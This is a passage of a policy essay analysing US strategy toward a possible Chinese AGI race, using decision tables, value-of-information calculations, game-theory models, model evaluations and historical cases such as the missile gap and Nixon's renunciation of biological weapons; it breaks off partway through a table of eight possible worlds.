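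By the time the Strasbourg papers turned up, the justification for the project no longer depended on Germany. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed that the bomb might be used against Japan. The Army had also built most of the expensive plants, so finishing the bomb would cost much less than the project as a whole. That low remaining cost, unlike the money already spent, could be a reason to continue, so officials who wanted a weapon against Japan had a coherent case.

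Political pressure also favored continuing the project. In March 1945, James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring severe criticism. Canceling the project would have meant explaining to Congress why so much money had produced nothing. Secrecy also limited how many people could question the project's purpose. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had no bomb, and later recalled that many colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity.

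An American AGI program could change its purpose in a similar way. Even if intelligence agencies later established that China had never been racing, the military might want the system for other wars, companies would want to sell it, and its managers would want to finish it. Officials considering such a program as a hedge against China should therefore account for the cost of completing it before approving it, and not count on ending it if the threat proves false.

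## Monitoring: what information is worth and how early it must come

The ability to speed up or stop a program is useful only if officials learn something that would make them do it. Decision analysts define the value of information as the best expected score officials can get with it minus the best they can get without it. By this measure, a report that wouldn't change anyone's choice has no value.

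### Putting a value on a report

If China is either racing toward AGI or not pursuing it, with a 50% chance of each, the earlier invented scores for the three US policies give expected scores of 55 for racing, 60 for monitoring and 50 for restraint. Without more information, officials would choose monitoring.

If US policymakers could learn China's posture for certain before choosing, they would race if China were racing, which scores 50, and choose restraint otherwise, which scores 90. The average is 70, so certainty is worth 10 points over the best choice made without it.

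Real intelligence is sometimes wrong. Suppose a source identifies China's posture correctly 80 percent of the time, whichever posture it is. Because officials started at 50 percent, a report that China is racing raises their estimate to 80 percent, and a report that it isn't lowers the estimate to 20 percent. They then recalculate the expected scores:

| Report | Chance China is racing | Racing | Monitoring | Restraint | Best choice |
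|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is racing | 80% | 52 | 48 | 26 | Racing |
| China isn't racing | 20% | 58 | 72 | 74 | Restraint |

The two reports are equally likely, so the expected score is

0.5 × 52 + 0.5 × 74 = 63.

The source is right four times out of five, but it is worth only 3 points, less than a third of the value of certainty. Its errors are harmful because officials act on them, with a regret of 40 for mistaken restraint and 30 for a needless race.

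A source that is right 90 percent of the time raises the expected score to 66.5, while one that is right 70 percent of the time raises it only to 60.5. At 70 percent, a report that China isn't racing is too weak to justify restraint, so officials would stay with monitoring unless the source reported a race. Below about 67 percent, neither report would change their choice, so the source would have no value.

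The value of certainty also depends on what officials already believe. It is worth the full 10 points to officials who put the chance of a Chinese race between 25 and 67 percent, but only 4 points at 10 percent and 3 points at 90 percent. It is also worth less to those who think China is probably fast-following. If that posture has a 60 percent chance and the other two have 20 percent each, certainty is worth 4 points, because most of the time it would only confirm the choice of monitoring.

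These figures apply to a report that arrives before officials choose a policy. Monitoring's score is already based on the assumption that the United States would notice a Chinese race and speed up, so these figures shouldn't be added to it.

A source can also do harm if officials trust it after it has become less reliable. Suppose Beijing learned how the 80 percent source worked and hid its program well enough that the source missed half of all races, while officials went on trusting it as before. Their expected score would fall to 57, below the 60 they could get by ignoring it. Officials therefore need to keep checking how reliable a source is, especially when its reports are reassuring.

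### The timing condition

Accurate information is no help if it comes too late to use. Let *D* be the detection delay, from the start of a Chinese race until US officials accept that it is happening. Let *R* be the response time, from that point until American countermeasures take effect, and let *T* be the time from the start of the race until China reaches a decisive capability, meaning one that would give it a lasting advantage. Monitoring works only if

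*D* + *R* < *T*.

Suppose China would need 24 months to build AGI. If the United States took 9 months to detect the race and 18 to build the power supply and data centers for a response, it would be 3 months too late. Preparing sites and power connections in advance might cut the response to 12 months, leaving 3 months to spare. Finishing construction a month sooner is worth as much as detecting the race a month earlier, and it is easier to verify, since officials can inspect a substation but can't know how long a secret program has escaped their notice.

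*D* includes the time it takes to persuade people. Analysts might see the first traces within weeks and then spend months arguing about them, and a president who already had a firm view of China might take even longer to convince.

Nobody knows *T*, so it makes more sense to start with the time that detection and response take and judge whether *T* is longer. If they take 21 months together, relying on monitoring is safe only if officials are confident that China couldn't build a decisive capability from scratch in that time. A China that was already fast-following would start much closer to that capability. If AI systems began to automate AI research, *T* could shrink quickly while the time needed to build a power plant stayed about the same.

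METR, an American organization that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of this pace. It estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours in public models.

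If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it would quadruple during a 7.2-month delay before officials responded. Tasks of 27 hours would become tasks of 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Task length would grow about tenfold in a year, which makes an annual intelligence assessment look far too infrequent.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Time horizons would then grow by a factor of about 3.5 to 4.7 during a 7.2-month delay. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to more than four months of progress.

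A fourfold increase in task length also isn't a fourfold increase in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than those that take 2 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length added a fairly constant amount of difficulty, so the recent doublings probably reflect real progress. They don't show whether any country is closer to a decisive capability, because METR's tasks don't measure military or economic power.

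### Signposts of a Chinese AGI effort

In its August report, CNAS recommended that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds. Each of the signposts below could help with that tracking, but any of them could also mislead.

| Signpost | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power China could put into one training run, and whether the state is pooling chips for one or two labs | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad don't appear in the count; better methods can reduce the number needed |
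| Data centers | The size, cooling and construction speed of a site, from satellite photographs | A building may be half empty, and a lab can split training across several ordinary sites |
| Power | Plans for a very large site, often before its chips arrive | China builds a great deal of power for other industries |
| Secrecy | A program that China considers strategic, if researchers stop publishing or traveling | Companies also keep secrets to protect profits, and a lab can publish one model while hiding a better one |
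| Hiring | Which labs are gathering top researchers and what they want them to work on | Ordinary competition for talent looks similar, and a secret program wouldn't advertise |
| State funding | A shift from subsidies for many firms to large sums for a few | Ordinary projects may carry an AGI label, while secret budgets don't appear at all |
| Tested model performance | How far Chinese models trail American ones, and whether the lag is shrinking | Testers see only the models China releases, and developers can tune a model for well-known tests |

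Changes in the inputs to AI development usually come first. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of US-China competition for the bank's clients, points out that growth in China's power grid would affect the contest years before it showed up in test results. But early signs are also the most ambiguous, since a new power line could serve a steelworks instead of a data center. Test results are much more specific, but they are available only after a model exists.

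Chips can be an unreliable signpost. JPMorganChase says DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 revealed a much narrower gap between the US and China than many people had expected. Americans who had judged China mainly by its hardware had missed how efficiently its engineers could train models. The bank adds that governments and companies in both countries have little incentive to disclose progress or difficulties.

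Watching several signposts helps only if one can be right when another is wrong. If officials pair the 80 percent source with an equally reliable one whose errors are unrelated, they can act when the reports agree and choose monitoring when they conflict, which raises the expected score from 63 to 65.4. If both sources rely on satellites that can't see into the same building, the second adds nothing. Interviews with Chinese researchers would therefore add more to a satellite count of data centers than further satellite photographs would.

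Outsiders may find it hard to judge what a lab is doing even when it cooperates fully. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. American intelligence agencies would have far less access to DeepSeek, which might also want to hide what they were looking for.

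CNAS also warns that the emergence of AGI might be neither distinct nor observable. Officials would then have to act on a combination of signs rather than wait for a single clear one.

### How the United States tests Chinese models

The US government already publicly monitors one of these signposts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models and compares them with American ones.

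CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025 and found that they trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In a statement published by NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it weaker at cyber and software tasks than leading American models, including older ones such as GPT-5, though better than earlier models with published weights.

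CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported on May 1 that it was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of about two months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, V4 Pro solved 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI has never published, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

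The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a smaller lag, but only in cyber abilities. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes AISI's finding that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. But AISI cautions that the result doesn't predict whether later open models will match the more recent jump in American models' cyber abilities.

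In July, the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its release. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Moonshot had claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable. The institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, found a large gap in cyber capabilities, the one area they examined. K3 scored 32 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while leading American models averaged 76 percent, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also reports. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in about 20.

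In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network by itself. The institutes called these results preliminary because they had run only a few tests and based K3's overall cyber score on just one.

K3's fourth place in Artificial Analysis's general ranking is compatible with its poor results in cyberattacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain the weakness. If so, the gap would be further evidence of fast-following, because a developer that copies answers this way may not acquire all of the stronger model's abilities.

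The United States shouldn't treat any of these lags as the time it has to spare. Estimates put V4 Pro two, four to seven, or eight months behind, depending on the evaluator and the tasks. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by about half in two months and almost fivefold in eight. The tests also cover only models that outsiders can use. American labs have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese labs may too, so the gap between the best systems on each side could be larger or smaller than the published one.

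Test results also go out of date quickly. AISI found that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, even though Anthropic hadn't released a new model. A Chinese lab could make a similar advance without outsiders noticing.

For now, evaluations are most useful for checking companies' claims and tracking the lag over time. If the lag shrank steadily on unpublished tests, that would be a reason to look more closely at chips and funding, but it wouldn't prove there was a race.

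### The missile gap

The United States once built a large arsenal partly because it feared a Soviet lead that didn't exist. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach North America, and in October it used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A committee appointed by President Dwight Eisenhower warned in November that the American bomber force might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet missiles by 1959. In August 1958, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 a year or two later.

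That estimate described what Soviet industry could build, but much of Washington took it as a forecast of what the Soviet Union would build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about Soviet missile production. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding large numbers of missiles, but they had covered too little of the country to rule out a hidden force. The flights over Soviet territory ended after Soviet air defenses shot down a U-2 in May 1960. That August, after more than a dozen missions that returned no film, the United States recovered its first photographs from a Corona spy satellite. That mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together.

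Settling the matter took another year of photographs. In June 1961, US intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, it cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably lower, and the United States was well ahead.

By then, the United States had committed to a much larger force. After Sputnik, Eisenhower had sped up the Atlas and Titan missile programs and the Polaris submarine program, and approved development of the Minuteman missile. In March 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to increase the planned Polaris fleet from 19 submarines to 29 and to double Minuteman production capacity. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines.

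Better intelligence might not have prevented all of this. In February 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters privately that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark when it became public. Kennedy still sent his request to Congress the next month. Polaris and Minuteman were also harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on a runway, so they were useful however many missiles Moscow had. But the size of the force is hard to explain without the missile gap. McNamara said in 1967 that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States wouldn't have needed so large an arsenal. He had recommended much of that force himself, so he had reason to blame poor information, but his account fits the order of events.

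The satellites easily met the timing condition, because the Soviet Union was nowhere near a decisive lead in 1961, but they came too late to inform the main American orders. Information therefore has to arrive before the rival can win, so that the United States doesn't fall behind, and also before the United States makes its own large commitments, so that it doesn't race needlessly. A government that thinks only about when the rival could win will tend to order everything at once, before it learns what it needs.

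For an AGI program, officials could pay for monitoring first and schedule each major contract to follow a fresh assessment of China. They would also need to decide in advance which findings would shrink or cancel the next contract, since Kennedy's defense secretary had concluded by February 1961 that there was no missile gap and the missile orders still went ahead. Waiting for assessments would delay the program. If the next assessment is six months away and China might be only a year from a decisive capability, officials may have to sign the contract before the assessment arrives.

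## When US policy changes what China does

In the tables of scores and regrets, China's posture doesn't depend on US policy. But an American program to build AGI first might lead Beijing to start its own, or convince it that it can't win. In either case, officials can't estimate the chance that China is racing and then pick a policy to suit, because the chance depends on the policy they pick.

### The spiral and deterrence models

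In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Robert Jervis described two models of how rivals respond to pressure. In the spiral model, both countries mainly want to be safe. Each arms to protect itself, regards its own weapons as obviously defensive and takes the other's as a sign of hostility, so each side's arming prompts the other to arm more. The usual example is Europe before the First World War. In the deterrence model, one country wants to expand and looks for signs that nobody will resist. Firmness holds it back, while concessions encourage it to go further, as Britain and France found with Hitler in the 1930s.

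If the spiral model fits China, a US race to build AGI would frighten Beijing into pursuing an AGI program it might not otherwise have wanted. But Beijing would see US restraint as a chance to overtake a rival only months ahead if the deterrence model fits.

Jervis didn't think either model was right in every case. Their supporters disagree largely about what the adversary wants, since pressure that stops an expansionist country can provoke a frightened one. US officials therefore have to judge China's intent, which is harder than usual here because they need to know what China would do under policies the United States hasn't tried.

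Trying a policy might not settle the argument either. If the United States sped up and China followed, believers in the spiral model would conclude that US pressure had provoked China, while believers in deterrence would say that China had always meant to race and that the United States had been wise to start early.

China might also respond very little to US policy. Its posture could depend mostly on its supply of chips and on whether its leaders think AGI is close. In that case, assuming that US policy doesn't affect China's posture would do little harm.

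### Reworking the payoff table

The table below uses the same invented scores as before, again without fast-following, but the chance that China races now varies with US policy.

| US policy | Chance of a Chinese race if pressure provokes it | Expected score | Chance of a Chinese race if weakness invites it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 80% | 52 | 20% | 58 |
| Monitoring | 50% | 60 | 60% | 56 |
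| Restraint | 20% | 74 | 80% | 26 |

If US pressure provokes China into racing, restraint is by far the best policy. If US weakness encourages China to race, restraint does very badly and racing does slightly better than monitoring. Two officials could therefore agree on every score in the original table and still recommend opposite policies, because they disagree about how China responds to US policy.

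Decision rules that assume fixed futures can't settle which policy to choose when US policy may change what China does. Maximin still favors racing even if pressure provokes China and racing has the worst expected score. Minimax regret compares policies under the same Chinese posture, although a different US policy might have produced a different posture.

If haste takes ten points off each of racing's scores, monitoring does at least as well as racing in every column, but it still may not be the best choice. Suppose China would race 10 percent of the time if the United States raced and 90 percent of the time if it only monitored. Racing would then have an expected score of 49 and monitoring 44, so the earlier conclusion against racing holds only if *p* is the same under both policies.

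Officials can still work out how large China's reaction would have to be to change their choice. With the original scores, racing beats monitoring only if the chance that China races under monitoring is more than 50 percent plus a quarter of the chance that it races when the US does. Even if an American race were certain to deter China, racing would beat monitoring only if China were more likely than not to race under monitoring. Restraint beats monitoring if the chance that China races under restraint is less than 12.5 percent plus half the chance under monitoring. For example, if China has a 50 percent chance of racing under monitoring, restraint has to bring that chance below 37.5 percent.

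Officials who can't decide between the two models can treat each one as a possible future. With the numbers in the table, monitoring has the highest expected score for anyone who thinks the spiral model has a 20 to 68 percent chance of being right. It also has the smallest maximum regret, at 14 points, compared with 22 for racing and 32 for restraint. These results depend heavily on the assumption that monitoring does little to alarm or tempt China.

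Both models could be partly right. A US crash program might frighten Beijing into racing, while a US halt might tempt it to race. If the chance of China racing were 70 percent under either policy and 30 percent under monitoring, monitoring would score 68, racing 53 and restraint 34.

Intelligence about how Beijing makes decisions can therefore be as useful as intelligence about what it is building. For officials who consider the two models equally likely, learning which one is right would be worth 8 points, close to the 10 points that certainty about China's posture was worth in the earlier example. They might learn more from an account of how Chinese leaders reacted to the AI Action Plan than from another photograph of a data center.

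### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study choices like these by giving both countries goals and asking how each would respond to the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma.

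In their model, two identical countries each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives *A*, the other receives *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either accelerated. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with a probability *x* of less than one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

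(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 100, *B* is 40, *x* is 20 percent and *c* is 10. Accelerating alone then gains 0.3 × 60 = 18, which is more than 10, so each country accelerates. The scores below list the United States first and China second.

| | China careful | China accelerates |
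|---|---|---|
| **US careful** | 70, 70 | 42, 78 |
| **US accelerates** | 78, 42 | 60, 60 |

Both would prefer 70 each to 60 each, but neither can get there by slowing down alone.

If *c* were 25 instead, accelerating against a careful rival would bring 63, less than the 70 from staying careful. Each country would then want to be careful if the other was, and to accelerate if the other did. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race to build it would greatly increase the risks of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate if it could be sure the other would too.

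In every game Abraham and colleagues analyze, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too. In the one-shot game, this is because the cost *c* doesn't grow when a second country joins the race. As in Tan's model of rival developers, a danger that both sides face anyway gives neither a reason to hold back. If a second racer did add to the danger, holding back could become the better choice. Suppose the cost were 25 with one country accelerating and 50 with two. If China accelerated, the United States would then get 20 by accelerating and 27 by staying careful. The case for racing in response to China therefore depends on whether American acceleration would add much to the existing danger.

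The advantage of coming first matters just as much. If a fast follower could expect 80 instead of 40, accelerating alone would gain only 6, less than the original cost of 10, and the dilemma would disappear. China's success at copying American models suggests *B* may be close to *A* today.

James Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues gives another reason to think the advantage of getting AGI first is smaller than many people fear. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon argues that AGI wouldn't change this, because an attacker would still have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work in an operation nobody could rehearse, and the defender could add decoys or hide weapons elsewhere.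 Even enormous economic growth wouldn't let the first country with AGI conquer a nuclear-armed rival, so Fearon sees less reason for extreme measures to stop China from getting there first.

The argument is persuasive about national survival but leaves out much of what US policymakers worry about. Fearon accepts, for example, that better targeting could help China seize Taiwan. Leaders also act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead a country to attack its rival's AI program even if such a strike were impossible.

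### Repetition and sabotage

Countries can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a game in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose both agree to be careful, and if one cheats, both accelerate from then on. The cheater gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before the other country responds, but cheating makes the dangerous outcome certain in the end. With the original numbers, and assuming the countries' choices don't change what they gain from AI before AGI arrives, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance that AGI arrives before the response is above 10/18, or about 56 percent.

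A promise to be careful is therefore much easier to keep if each country can catch the other cheating quickly. Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each month. If catching a cheat and responding took six months, AGI would have a 26 percent chance of arriving in that time. If it took two years, the chance would be 71 percent. Cheating would be worthwhile only in the second case. The agreement would also weaken as AGI came closer, even if detection stayed as fast.

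Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches more pessimistic results. Root starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The competition gets worse at each stage as Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and possible preemptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems, which could give both countries a reason to support nonproliferation.

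Root disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about how repeated interaction affects rivals, so it is too simple to say that rivals learn to cooperate if they meet often enough. Repetition helps when a country that cheats can expect to be punished later. If a breakthrough or a first strike could end the contest, that punishment might never come.

Some strategists have proposed keeping the peace through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each country would know that a bid for AI dominance would lead rivals to disrupt its training runs or damage its data centers. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If that is right, fear of American sabotage would give Beijing little reason to hold back, though it might still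 spend heavily on protecting its laboratories and see American threats as hostile.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Better information about China could also change how both countries behave. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each starts with some capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The winner uses the technology, and if it turns out to be unsafe, both states suffer the same disaster.

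A race is more decisive when a small lead is more likely to bring victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win the race. In the extreme case, the state with even the slightest lead always wins. If losing is 90 percent as bad as a disaster, the leader will make the technology completely safe only when its lead is at least 90 percent of the performance it would give up for full safety. With half that lead, it accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster, and with a tenth of that lead, a 90 percent chance.

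If both states learn that the gap between their capabilities is large, they can relax, but if they learn that it is small, they cut corners on safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when luck plays a large part in the race, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than secrecy. In one set of simulations, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than secrecy once a lead worth a tenth of the cost of full safety gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning.

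They illustrate this with the early work on the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942, American and British officials understood the task much better, and spending rose sharply. The Soviet launch of Sputnik is their example of public knowledge setting off a race between close rivals. The United States had neglected the speed of its own satellite program, but it put a satellite into orbit less than four months after Sputnik.

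South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between the late 1970s and 1990 without setting off a regional race. These cases fit the model well, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

Publishing an evaluation that shows China eight months behind might calm the race if winning it depends largely on luck. If progress toward AGI has become predictable, publishing one that shows China two months behind might make both sides hurry. METR's steady trend is a reason to worry that governments will see AI as a decisive race. Washington can gather information without publishing all of it, but it would then give up the chance to calm the race by showing Beijing that the gap is wide.

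Hostility increases the danger too. In the model, each state spends less on safety the more it would hate to see its rival win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a related model in which a state that is behind and only moderately hostile to the leader won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this related model, a wider gap lowers the danger when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. American measures that widen the lead but also increase hostility could therefore leave the United States less safe.

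Warning Beijing about the dangers of AI might not slow China down either. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that remain exposed to a dangerous technology even after they stop improving it. A severe but constant danger can't stop the race, and increasing it makes the race last longer because the firms have less to lose. The firms hold back because of the extra danger from the next advance. If this applies to countries, evidence that the next generation of AI would be much harder to control should encourage restraint more than general warnings that AI is already dangerous.

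### When a hedge looks like a race

Preparing sites and power for data centers would hedge against a Chinese race to AGI, but Chinese analysts could see it as the first stage of an American race. They would be watching the United States for the same signposts that Americans watch for in China, and would find them just as hard to interpret.

Abraham and colleagues note that security dilemmas are especially severe when countries can't tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI makes such distinctions difficult. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's military and civilian uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine both countries' economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military AI recognizable, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others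 can check. That could reassure a rival about weapons, but it would do less to reassure it about AGI, which a company could develop as a commercial product and a government could later adapt for war.

Some hedges are less alarming to Beijing than others. Backup power for hospitals or better protection against cyberattacks would help the United States survive a Chinese breakthrough without bringing an American one closer. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, but Beijing could easily see some of its measures against AI-enabled weapons as threats.

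Protecting AI laboratories creates a similar problem. Mueller lists hardening and concealing AGI facilities among the ways to discourage an attack, and transparency among the ways to reassure a rival. Hiding a laboratory makes it harder to bomb, but China would also expect to find hidden laboratories if the United States were racing in secret. Stronger security for model weights avoids much of this problem because it protects the system without hiding the laboratory.

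### What makes restraint believable

A promise to hold back is believable if a country that was secretly racing wouldn't be willing to make it. Suppose that convincing Beijing of American restraint is worth 10 points to a US government that really is holding back and 15 points to one that is secretly racing, because China would lower its guard. Either government would give a speech promising restraint, since it would lose almost nothing by doing so, and Beijing would learn nothing from the speech. Letting inspectors count the chips in the largest data centers might lose the restrained government 4 points by revealing some secrets, and the racing one 30 by exposing its program. Only the restrained government would agree to inspections, so Beijing could treat agreement as evidence of restraint.

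Any proposal for the two countries to slow down together would need signals of this kind. The signals would also have to cover private companies, since a president's promise means little if American companies can ignore it. Laws limiting training runs would be more convincing than a statement of intent, because repealing them would take time and happen in public.

The more easily the United States can return to racing, the less its restraint reassures China. Monitoring has this weakness because it relies on the United States being able to speed up. Washington could reduce this problem by keeping options that take months to use and are easy to see, such as an empty site that would need thousands of workers before it could be used to train AI models. China would then have some warning, but the United States would also respond more slowly to a secret Chinese program.

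### Giving up biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. A six-month government review had found that they offered no compelling military advantage. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Nixon renounced both lethal biological weapons and those meant only to make people ill, and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of existing stocks. He extended the ban to toxins three months later.

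As a hedge, the United States could still do defensive research on immunization and safety, including any work on "offensive aspects" needed to determine how to defend itself. The CIA was also to keep watching other countries' programs, and officials were to review the American one every year. The same memorandum treated chemical weapons differently, with Nixon promising not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first but keeping the ability to retaliate with them.

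According to the State Department's history of the period, the announcement was meant to lead to treaties. In 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling these weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. Within about two years, the Soviet Union had begun secretly expanding its program on a large scale through a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. The wider program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

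The Soviet program was already decades old by 1969, so American restraint didn't create it, although its expansion while the United States disarmed seems to support the deterrence model. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that people in the program hadn't believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were hiding their work better. If he was right, they were reacting to an imagined race, which is closer to the spiral model. The defensive research that made renunciation safer for the United States would also have made it harder to believe, because Moscow couldn't easily check what American laboratories were doing.

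*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds it plausible that Nixon renounced biological weapons partly to persuade poorer countries that they weren't worth having, although secret American trials had shown how many people the weapons could kill. The renunciation also helped produce a treaty that most countries have since joined. Soviet cheating shows that signing the treaty wasn't enough to restrain a determined rival, but not that restraint failed altogether.

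The United States could survive being wrong about Moscow because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after the expansion began. The United States could survive a similar mistake about China if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would still work after AGI. But if AGI could give its owner a decisive advantage within two years, discovering the mistake after 15 years would be too late.

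## Testing AI strategy against several futures

The harm to the United States from misjudging China's aims depends partly on what advanced AI can eventually do and how long a lead in it lasts. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, combines these uncertainties with the question of China's aims to describe eight possible worlds. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman has built AI systems in the US government. They want Washington to plan for all eight worlds instead of relying on one forecast.

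### Eight possible worlds

The first question is whether AI will reach superintelligence and become able to keep improving itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" AI, which is excellent at some tasks, poor at others, and stops improving for a long time. The second is whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, for example by stealing a model or training their own on its answers. Copying would be hard if the best AI also required scarce chips, huge data sets and experienced staff. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using AI and reproducing American advances.

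Each question has two answers, which makes eight combinations.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | What the United States should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Achievable | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them; work with Beijing to avoid losing control of AI |
| 2 | Achievable | Hard | Not racing | Keep research spending high without a crash program; let safety work keep pace; give allies selective access |
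| 3 | Achievable | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier while strengthening defenses; cooperate, even with China, to keep the technology from rogue states and terrorists |
| 4 | Achievable | Easy | Not racing | Weigh holding back; if it goes ahead, use a brief lead to build defenses or to block others |
| 5 | Out of reach | Hard | Racing | Fund research and manufacturing below emergency levels; spread American AI quickly at home and abroad |
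| 6 | Out of reach | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety, accountability and sharing the gains; export safe systems selectively |
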